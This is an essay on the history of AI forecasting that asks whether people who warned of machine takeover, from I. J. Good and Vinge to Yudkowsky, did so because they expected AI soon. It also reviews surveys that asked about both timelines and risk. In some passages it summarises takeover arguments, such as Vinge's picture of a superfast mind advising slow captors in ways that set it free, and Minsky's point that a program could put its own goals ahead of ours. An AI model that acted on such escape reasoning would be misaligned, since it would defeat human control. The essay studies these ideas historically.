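Good is the clearest case of someone who expected an intelligence explosion soon and also feared what might follow. Muehlhauser traced four of Good's forecasts to their original texts.

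| Written | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 (1984 to 2004) | 24 |

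The range in the first row comes from Good's own formula, "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives between 13 and 30 years. The forecasts are not for exactly the same thing, since an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at all intellectual work, while a useful artificial brain might not. Even so, Good pushed the expected date back by sixteen years in the eight years between the second forecast and the fourth, so he thought the event was further away in 1970 than he had in 1962.

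Good explained the 1962 guess by arguing that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but that a small further increase in cost would produce a baby Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better and much cheaper one. He put the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 dollars, give or take a factor of ten (about $50 million to $5 billion), although nobody knew how to begin building such a machine.

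Good's view of the danger changed much less than the date he forecast. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". The outcome would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It also contains Good's best-known sentence, which calls this machine the last invention we need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. In 1970 he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and proposed an association for the purpose. In 1982 he sketched a machine that would work out theories of ethics from examples of behaviour that people considered ethical.

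The argument that a machine able to design better machines would endanger people doesn't depend on a date, so anyone who accepts it for 1978 should accept it for 2078 too. The expected date did affect how urgent the danger seemed. Good wanted the discussion of safeguards finished by 1980, four years before the earliest year in the range he forecast in 1970.

Good's forecast and his fear were connected, though. He assumed that a machine at the level of a baby would need only a little more money to reach the level of a genius, which makes both an early date and a sudden loss of control more likely. The missed dates are weak evidence about this assumption. In 1978 nobody had a machine with the all-round abilities of a lizard, so Good had gone wrong at the earliest stage, which he thought was the hardest, and he might still have been right about the later ones.

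Good was also less clearly overconfident than he seems. His 1959 guess applied only if somebody built the machine within a hundred years, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose he meant 70%, and that his range covered two-thirds of the possibilities, with the rest split evenly between earlier and later dates. He would then have given a useful artificial brain by 1989 a probability of about 58%, and it is not surprising when a forecast like that fails. His 1962 forecast sounds much more confident because it gave a single year, 1978, but he introduced it with "for what it is worth".

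By 1970, his forecast was also not far from those of others in the field. His estimate of 24 years would have put him just outside the most optimistic quarter of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972, who expected human-level intelligence within 20 years. He was forecasting something harder than that, so he was probably more optimistic than this comparison suggests, but many of his contemporaries who issued no warning gave similar dates.

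Good became gloomier as he got older. In an autobiographical note from 1998, he recalled the opening line of the 1965 paper and suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". By then, three of his four forecast dates had passed and the century had only two years left. If his fear had come from the early forecasts, it should have faded as those forecasts failed.

### Forecasters who did not warn

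Simon's forecasts were at least as bold as Good's. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. In 1964 he told Burck that he still stood by these predictions. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

The *Fortune* article was about the fear that computers would overwhelm people. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell told Burck that a program would one day do practically everything a human brain can do, but Burck reported no worry on their part about what would happen next. In his 1960 passage on jobs, Simon had expected people to spend less time on the daily work of an organisation and more on maintaining the system that did it. He imagined that managers' jobs would change, but did not suggest that people might lose control of the system.

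Minsky was nearly as bold. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" and that he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of the work. Three years later, in Burck's article, he expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. He also thought people might have a machine capable of reasonable conversation in ten years, in five if they worked hard, or never if they loafed. In 1967 he forecast success within a generation.

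Minsky wrote in these years that the coming era might be "dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". Burck quoted this to illustrate Minsky's optimism, though it could be read as a warning. Minsky does not seem to have presented machine dominance as a danger in these early forecasts.

Some people who heard such forecasts doubted them. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704 computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "How long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

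Claude Shannon, whom Muehlhauser counts among the sensible doubters of the period, explicitly linked the danger of takeover to when it might come. In 1963 he discussed what people would do if machines became smarter than us and started to take over. He answered that, judging by the machines of the day and the difficulty of programming anything general, that bridge was "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross it".

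Shannon's answer supports the suspicion that fear of takeover depended on short timelines, because he set the danger aside on the grounds that human-level AI was far off. Someone who shared his other views but expected it sooner might well have been worried. But he didn't say there how likely people would be to lose control of such machines if they existed. The same reasoning appears in Oxford University Press' essay on Turing, where the reassurance that the time to plan for a disaster is far off also depends on a forecast, in this case Turing's distant dates.

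### The quotation in *Life*

A famous quotation in Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* article would, if accurate, make Minsky a much better example of someone who both expected advanced AI soon and feared it. The article quotes him as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself and reach genius level within months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". The article also credits Minsky with saying that if computers got control, people might survive only on sufferance, and with luck as pets.

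Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and decades later he still called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust Darrach. Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office. The team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and claimed that it could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

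The denial has weaknesses too. Minsky had reason to disown an embarrassing forecast, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years" of hard work. But Minsky had sounded more hopeful than that in 1967, and the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981. The earliest similar statement Muehlhauser found by McCarthy is from 1977.

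On balance, the quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970. Raphael's account and the errors about Shakey, neither of which depends on Minsky's word, show that Darrach was willing to invent things. The remark about pets comes from the same article, so it is just as doubtful.

Darrach also wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's timetable was wishful and often said "give us 15 years". According to the article, they all agreed that the machine would come and that it could wipe out war and poverty. If that part is accurate, researchers with short timelines in 1970 were mostly hopeful about the machine.

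### Warnings from 1976 to 1988

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, feared instead that people would surrender control to computers. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, however capable the computers became, because judgement draws on human experience that a machine can't share. He was also troubled that institutions already relied on large programs that nobody fully understood. His fear did not depend on a forecast of human-level AI, because people could surrender control even to quite stupid machines.

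Weizenbaum did not expect such AI soon. In 1983 he reviewed a book about Japan's Fifth Generation project for The New York Review of Books. He recalled Simon and Newell's ambition to build machines that could handle every problem the human mind can, and judged that it "remains as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago".

Minsky gave his own warning in 1984, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He argued that it is dangerous to leave the choice of means to any servant, because we may find out too late that the servant has misinterpreted our goals. People also can't just state their goals more carefully, because they are unclear about what they want. Minsky thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more and more powerful. He wrote that "it would require but the slightest accident of careless design" for them to put their own goals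 ahead of ours.

By this time Minsky was no longer predicting AI within a generation and had adopted McCarthy's range of four to 400 years. *Fortune* reported in 1984 that he thought expert systems were based largely on twenty-year-old techniques, and that truly significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs. He is not known to have given a warning in the 1960s, when he was making confident forecasts, and the one he gave in the 1980s came after he had stopped making them. Longer timelines didn't necessarily make him more afraid. He had had two more decades to think about the problem, and he was writing the afterword to a novel about a dangerous program, where the subject would naturally come up. Still, if expecting AI soon was what made people afraid, we would expect Minsky to have warned in the 1960s.

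In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the computing power of the human brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He also wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because a machine only as clever as a person would have enormous advantages in any competition.

Moravec still wanted people to build these machines. He thought "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable", because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a culture that stood still. A large and diverse culture that grew fast enough might survive indefinitely, even if machines carried it on. He therefore accepted much of what the others feared, and was not simply warning against it.

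### The early figures compared

The table sets out each person's forecast and attitude to takeover. It follows these rules:

- The date is the one the person gave for machines that match or surpass human intelligence. Forecasts about narrower abilities, such as chess, do not count.
- "Warned" means that the person issued a takeover warning, unless the entry names a different fear.
- "No warning found" refers only to the statements discussed above.
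- The quotations in *Life* are left out.

| Person | Year | Expected date | Stance on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | 1863 | None ("in the course of ages") | Warned, half in jest |
| Turing | 1951 | Within 1,000 years, if at all | Warned, with irony |
| Simon | 1957–1964 | A "visible future"; 1980 for "any work" | No warning found |
| Good | 1959–1970 | Between 1978 and 2000 | Warned, but also hoped for utopia |
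| Wiener | 1960 | None (not for "a long time") | Warned |
| Samuel | 1960–1964 | None | Dismissed the danger |
| Minsky | 1961–1967 | Within a lifetime, later "within a generation" | No warning found |
| Shannon | 1963 | A long way off, if ever | Set the danger aside |
| Weizenbaum | 1976 | None | Warned of people surrendering judgement |
| Minsky | 1984 | None (four to 400 years in 1981) | Warned |
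| Moravec | 1988 | About 2010 to 2030, for computing power | Saw a threat, urged going ahead |

This count excludes Weizenbaum, who feared something different, and Moravec, who accepted the risk. Of the remaining nine entries, three have early dates (Simon, Good and the young Minsky), and only Good's includes a warning. Four of the six with distant dates or none include a warning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings tracked overconfident forecasts, but the numbers are far too small to rely on. If the *Life* quotations were genuine, the young Minsky would count as a warner, and two-thirds of the entries in each group would include a warning.

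The sample is also hand-picked. Later writers remember Butler, Wiener and Good largely because they warned of takeover, while few people now read Hartree's reassurances to BBC listeners. The table therefore can't show what proportion of early computer scientists feared takeover, or whether those with short timelines feared it more often. Missing dates are also hard to interpret. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no indication of how soon their authors expected human-level AI, so someone like Wiener may have had a shorter timeline in mind than his published work suggests.

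A few cases are still enough to disprove a sweeping claim. Butler and Turing took the idea of takeover seriously, or at least half seriously, without expecting it soon. Simon published a forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and didn't mention losing control of them.

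## Did those who feared AI between 1990 and 2012 expect it soon?

Many of those who feared AI expected it soon, at least in the 1990s. Several of the best-known people who warned of takeover in that decade thought machines might overtake human intelligence by about 2030. One of them, the computer scientist Bill Joy, became afraid because somebody had persuaded him that this would happen soon. This is the best historical evidence that warnings tracked overconfident forecasts, but the evidence is weaker after 2001. Yudkowsky, who became the most influential person warning of takeover in these years, made his boldest forecasts while he still hoped that AI would save everyone, and he mostly stopped naming dates once he was afraid of it.

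Much of the discussion took place in a small circle of futurists. The Extropians, whose mailing list opened in 1991, talked about AI, atom-by-atom manufacturing, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and copying minds into computers. The economist Robin Hanson was an early member, Bostrom joined in 1995, and Yudkowsky took part as a teenager. He later started a second list, SL4, for people who already took such ideas for granted. This circle supplied 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined.

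Its members did not all agree. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on an essay by Vernor Vinge about machines overtaking humans, and 13 did. One objected that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and power failures would interrupt any runaway.

### Warnings with dates attached

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so he tied his forecast to specific years, adding that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030".

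Vinge was less certain than his opening lines suggest. Some researchers thought a single nerve cell might compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of the day could be ten billion times weaker than the human brain, and he accepted that the Singularity might then never happen. Ten years later, in a note printed with *Technological Singularity*, a revision of the essay, he still thought his range of dates, which ends four years from now, was reasonable.

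Vinge listed human extinction as one possible result, and his unease depended partly on the date. He wrote that he might be more comfortable viewing these events "from one thousand years remove ... instead of twenty". But his argument that people could not control such a machine does not depend on the date. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He thought a ban would fail too, because any government that gave up the research would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

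Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, opened *March of the Machines* (1997) with a picture of the year 2050, in which machines rule the Earth. He may have expected human-level AI well before then, but describing a world 53 years away was much less bold than Good's forecasts in the 1960s.

Hugo de Garis was overconfident about what he could build, but he did not expect a catastrophe soon. In the 1990s, at a laboratory in Kyoto, he set out to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001, and he did not succeed. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that people who wanted to build godlike machines would fight those who wanted to stop them, and that billions would die late in the twenty-first century. The failed project counts against his judgement as an engineer but has little bearing on whether such a war is likely.

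Joy is the clearest case of a short timeline causing fear. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), the Sun Microsystems co-founder wrote that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction. In 1998 he met Ray Kurzweil, who gave him a strong argument that they were possible in the near term. Joy was taken aback, partly because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. After reading Kurzweil's new book and other writing on the subject, he concluded that advances in computing might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He called on researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, which also included genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

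An enthusiast's forecast turned Joy, who had not been worried, into one of the best-known warners of his time. That doesn't mean Joy was credulous. He and Vinge named dates typical of futurists in general. The futurists in the AI Impacts collection who made forecasts before 2000, including enthusiasts, had a median date of 2031. Joy and Vinge differed from them in fearing what would happen next.

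### Yudkowsky's hopeful years

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced two new web pages to the Extropians. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" One of the pages, "Staring into the Singularity", started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what would happen once computers were doing the research. The first doubling would take two years, but the machines would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so in theory the machines would become infinitely fast within four years of matching humans.

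A surviving version of the essay gives 2021 as the date of the match with the human brain and adds that Yudkowsky would like to achieve it sooner. That date may not go back to 1996, since a reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version older than 2000.

By 1999 he did fear human extinction, but from nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and was virtually certain that somebody would deliberately misuse it. In the same year he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, to surpass humans. He hoped that superintelligent AI would arrive before nanotechnology and prevent the disaster.

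In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, originally to build AI. In 2001 the institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", though it warned that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both dates outwards until the event seemed unlikely to fall outside them. The institute had not built such an AI by 2020.

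Yudkowsky moved from hope to alarm over several years. In the 1990s he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. By 2001 he was writing at length about how to give a machine friendly goals, so he already saw a problem, but he expected to solve it. He concluded only in the following years that an AI built without a solution would probably kill everyone.

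Yudkowsky's most overconfident dates therefore came before he was seriously alarmed about AI, with some overlap around 2000 and 2001. His confidence in his own work lasted longer. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* includes a 2005 recruitment page in which he suggested that his latest theory might allow a very small team of brilliant people to build AI. He committed to a date once more in 2017, when he took $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan and agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

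In 1996, Yudkowsky already expected superhuman machines within a few decades, but this did not make him afraid of AI, and he wanted to hurry the machines along. He came to fear AI later, when he stopped believing that intelligence would make a machine good and so raised his estimate of the risk if a superhuman one were built.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel published his critique in June 2022, after Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" had treated extinction through AI as almost certain. Garfinkel feared that readers, especially newcomers, were adopting this probability out of respect for Yudkowsky. Jotto999 (2022) had made a similar complaint a month earlier in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other clever person who had spent a long time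 on the subject, though he did not tell people to ignore Yudkowsky. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

The failed forecasts of 1999 and 2001 were Garfinkel's two clearest examples. His next came from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky called the typical outcome he had in mind "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would have a few deep insights and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated knowledge. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had offered weak reasons for such an extreme forecast. One was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the design for a mind can be short. But a short program might still need enormous computing power to learn anything.

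Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's confidence in the danger itself. Yudkowsky has recalled giving AI doom a probability of around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel argued that the case for doom at that time depended heavily on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, and that nobody had yet answered several good reasons to expect slower change. If Garfinkel is right, Yudkowsky overestimated how dangerous advanced AI would be once built, as well as how fast AI would progress.

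Some critics replied that Yudkowsky had been too young for the early forecasts to count. One commenter compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people in their late teens or early twenties decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then start an organisation to deal with it. He has a point, because a plan for one's life is a different kind of evidence from an idle opinion. But Yudkowsky made both of the clearly wrong forecasts before turning 23, and people's judgement often improves after that age.

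Yudkowsky has also retracted his early work, and on his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky's essays about his past mostly explain why he was slow to see the danger of AI, and do not address his habit of making dramatic forecasts. But Yudkowsky (2021) had already discussed the 1999 dates in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In an imaginary conversation there, he called his younger self "plainly and simply wrong" and said that almost nobody was putting probability distributions on forecasts at the time.

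That excuse is only partly convincing. In 1959 Good had given a range around his date, and in 1993 Vinge had done the same in an essay Yudkowsky knew well. Neither gave a full probability distribution, but both showed that a futurist could admit uncertainty about a date. Yudkowsky's better point was that his own failure did not prove that everyone else must fail.

Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI safety, made the most substantial reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He said many people have cleaner records only because they never made a large claim. He also credited Yudkowsky with seeing early that AI might be extremely dangerous, a view many others later adopted. Ngo thought deference is mainly useful for finding out which ideas deserve attention, and that the exact probabilities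 matter less.

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but thought this was little help in judging whether the risk was 5% or 99%, since a pioneer may be early because he went beyond the evidence. Garfinkel also conceded that he had chosen the first examples that came to mind and had not properly defended his conclusion about how much people should defer. He said he might have dropped an example about whether a capable AI must behave as though it were pursuing a single consistent goal. He also noted that Hanson had judged poorly in the same debate by praising Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense facts that now looks like a dead end.

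Part of the 2008 forecast now looks wrong. Companies train the leading AI systems in enormous data centres, and more than a billion people were using AI before any system could take over its own development. Nobody has seen what happens when AI can do all of its own research, so Yudkowsky may still be right that progress will then be very sudden.

Garfinkel's critique is strongest as a reason to discount Yudkowsky's numbers. The misses of 1999 and 2001, the basement scenario and the later near-certainty of doom all suggest overconfidence, which even Ngo accepted. The critique is a much weaker reason to discount Yudkowsky's arguments, which readers can check for themselves, or the estimates of people who reached their own conclusions. Garfinkel himself thought the risk deserved extremely serious attention.

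### Early dates without much fear

Kurzweil accepted nearly all of Joy's forecast but did not share his alarm. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029 and later put the Singularity in 2045. His first book on intelligent machines, in 1990, did not discuss the danger. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader asks whether we are risking the survival of the human race for the benefits he describes.

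Joy reported that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which, taken literally, allows for a risk of nearly 50% from all the new technologies together. Many people who warn about AI today would give a lower figure for the risk. Kurzweil counts as unworried because of his attitude, and perhaps not his probabilities.

Kurzweil's forecasts are also hard to score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* says most of them have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Such loopholes make a forecast hard to score whether it is optimistic or warns of disaster.

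Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, was bolder than Kurzweil. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". The condition in the title makes it hard to say he was wrong, but 2016 passed without a Singularity. Goertzel was very familiar with the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, because he had worked with the Singularity Institute. In 2010 he wrote an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end humanity.

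Within this circle, a short timeline does little to distinguish the worried from the hopeful. Goertzel and the young Yudkowsky had some of the earliest dates and wanted AI to arrive even sooner. The circle's members did expect AI earlier than AI researchers outside it, so whether the warners' timelines look short may depend on whom they are compared with.

### Worry without a firm date

"How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1998) makes the case that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, and it is easy to misread as Bostrom's own forecast. He estimated that matching the brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. If computers kept improving at the usual rate, they would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. In a later postscript, he explained that he had meant to present one side of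 the argument. Overall, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and he stressed how uncertain the timing was.

He was nevertheless very worried. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, he described how people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence goals that led it to wipe out humanity. He thought it would be misguided to put the risk of an existential disaster from all causes below 25%. His concern did not depend on AI arriving soon, because he was considering humanity's whole future.

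The Singularity Institute had also become much more cautious about dates by 2010, one of the two years it had once named as most likely. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010), the institute admitted that it "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur". It cited the failed hopes of the Dartmouth workshop and said that nobody could have much confidence in AI arriving within the next few decades, but that nobody could rule it out either. With so much at stake, it argued, people should prepare for the possibility.

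They had also moved away from Vinge's method. Vinge had based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, while Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and would need new insight. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky later argued that graphs of available computing power can't produce a date on their own, because the date also depends on two things they don't show: how well people understand intelligence, and how much computing power they would need at a given level of understanding.

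The institute may have given up its dates partly because they were about to fail, and a group that names no date can't be proved wrong about one. But it kept warning about AI after it dropped the dates, which would be odd if the forecast had been the warning's main support. Its argument in 2010 was that an AI with almost any goal could use resources that people need to live, and that argument doesn't depend on when such an AI is built.

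Two years later Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, and Anna Salamon published the chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They argued only that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, an early version of the chapter, also refers to human-level AI "in this century". They also argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, and that a controlled one could bring enormous benefits. Their forecast is hard to call overconfident, but it is so modest that little can be said against it until the end of the century.

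### An early date that may prove right

Shane Legg feared AI and expected it soon, which fits the suspicion that the people who warned were those with short timelines. In a 2011 interview with Kruel, he named AI as his number one risk for the century. But he may turn out not to have been overconfident. At the end of 2011 he repeated his forecast for human-level AI as a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2001, he gave some probability to much later dates.

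Fifteen years later, Legg has hardly changed his mind about the timing. "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (Digg, November 2026) reported that on 25 November he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By "Minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking that ordinary people can typically do, which is an easier target than doing nearly all human intellectual work. Legg is also judging his own forecast, and he works for a company that is trying to make it come true. Still, 2028 no longer looks absurdly early, though many of his contemporaries would have thought it was.

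If Legg is right, at least one person who warned about AI in this period will have been correct to expect it soon. That would not show whether Legg's fear was justified.

### The four combinations

Some people also thought AI was far off and saw little reason to worry. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why he had not chosen to spend his life worrying about the Singularity. His main reason was that people had to answer vastly easier questions first.

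Aaronson changed course in 2022, when AI was advancing quickly, and went to OpenAI to work on AI safety. This fits the idea that concern rises as timelines shorten. But he also went because he thought researchers finally had real systems on which to test their ideas.

The table gives one person for each combination of timeline and concern. "Early" means the person expected human-level or superhuman AI by about 2030. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that all four combinations existed but not how common each was.

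| | High concern | Low concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Vinge, 1993: would be surprised by a date after 2030, and thought extinction possible (Vinge) | Kurzweil, 1999: Turing test by 2029, and worth the risk (*The Age of Spiritual Machines*) |
| **Later or very uncertain** | Bostrom, 1998–2002: less than 50% by 2033 according to his later postscript, but a serious threat to survival ("How Long Before Superintelligence?" and his 2002 paper) | Aaronson, 2008: far off, and not worth a career of worry (*The Singularity Is Far*) |

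## In surveys that asked about both dates and danger, did the two go together?

Earlier dates and higher risk estimates went together only weakly where anyone has measured the link. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, people who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give a higher risk of human extinction or disempowerment, but the dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Among AI researchers more broadly, the median date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the median risk stayed at 5%. Most other surveys asked about both, but nobody published whether the people who gave earlier dates also gave higher risks.

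Most of these surveys asked people to estimate the risk assuming that human-level AI exists. People who expected it sooner might still give higher estimates, since an early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe. Where a survey instead asked about the risk by a certain date, shorter timelines would raise the answers even among people who thought AI equally dangerous, because they would think it more likely to exist by then.

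### Computer scientists in 1972

The 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which supplied the baseline dates for the early 1970s, also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he may not have run the poll himself.

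The word "ultimate" set no deadline, so a scientist could call the risk substantial whether they expected such machines in 1985 or 2050. But the options were crude, and someone who thought takeover was 5% likely could have chosen either "negligible" or "substantial". Most respondents thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so those who worried about takeover were not necessarily gloomy about AI in general.

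Michie published a graph of the dates but only one sentence about takeover, so the paper doesn't show whether the scientists who worried about takeover were the ones who expected human-level machines soonest. However, if 100 people answered both questions in the reported proportions, 50 saw a real risk of takeover and 27 expected human-level machines within 20 years. At least 23 of the 50 worried people must therefore have expected a longer wait, even if all 27 with short timelines were worried.

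The totals show only that at least 23 of the 50 people worried about takeover did not expect human-level AI soon. If dates had no bearing on worry, the number would be 36 or 37. But the link could also be strong, with all 27 people with short timelines worried, compared with only 23 of the other 73 (32%).

Michie did not report how many people answered the question about takeover, so it's possible that none of the worried people had longer timelines. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) reports that 63 people answered the question about dates, so the 27% with short timelines were about 17 people. If only 30 people answered the takeover question, about 15 of them were worried, and all 15 could have been among those 17. We can be sure that at least one worried person had a longer timeline only if more than 34 people answered.

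The 27% figure is also slightly uncertain. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the five points on Michie's graph as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. These add up to only 62%, so they are probably numbers of people. In that case, 18 of 62 respondents (29%) expected human-level machines within 20 years, and the minimum falls from 23 in 50 to 21 in 50.

The scientists' median estimate for human-level machines was 50 years away, in about 2022. That is longer than in almost all later surveys, where the median was usually 30 to 40 years. Grace suspects that some of them would have said 35 years if the poll had offered more than about five options. About half of those who answered the takeover question saw a real risk, even though the group as a whole did not expect human-level machines soon.

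### Three surveys of people interested in human-level AI

Nobody seems to have asked about both dates and danger again until 2009. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington (*How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, 2010). The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

The question about danger asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an AI passed the Turing test. People answered it three times, supposing that the AI came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 gave more than 60% in every case, but others gave much lower figures. Most of the group expected human-level AI fairly soon, so expecting it soon was not enough to make people agree about the danger.

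Only four people gave the same probability for all three developers. The other 17 thought the danger depended at least partly on who built the AI. Goertzel and colleagues did not say whether the four most worried people gave earlier dates than the rest, and a comparison based on only four people would have been weak evidence.

In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) came closer to testing the link. They polled attendees at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011 and received 35 replies, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those requiring scientific creativity or social skills. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Respondents also gave probabilities for five kinds of outcome, from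 "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe".

People with later 10% dates tended to give more probability to a neutral outcome. The correlation was very strong, at 0.8 out of a possible 1, so people with earlier dates must have tended to give more probability to good or bad outcomes. Many respondents gave substantial weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Early dates therefore seem to have gone with a belief that AI would matter enormously, for better or worse, rather than with fear alone.

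This makes sense if people's dates and expectations came from the same picture of AI. Someone who imagines a machine that soon surpasses every human will probably expect it either to solve most of our problems or to cause a disaster, while someone who imagines slow progress towards useful software may expect a late date and mild consequences. Kurzweil and Vinge also fit this explanation, since they had similar dates but disagreed about whether to be afraid.

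But the sample is very weak. Sandberg and Bostrom called it an informal poll of a self-selected group and warned that some people had come together and probably shared the same views. At least three-quarters of the 10% dates fell between 2015 and 2030, and the latest was 2080. One or two people with very late dates and mild expectations could have produced much of the correlation.

They also reported only the strongest results. They had compared about 120 pairs of answers and expected about six to look significant by chance, so they set a strict threshold. Only three pairs passed. With so few replies, a correlation had to reach about 0.6 to pass, so people who predicted early dates could have been moderately more likely to expect catastrophe without the link appearing in the report.

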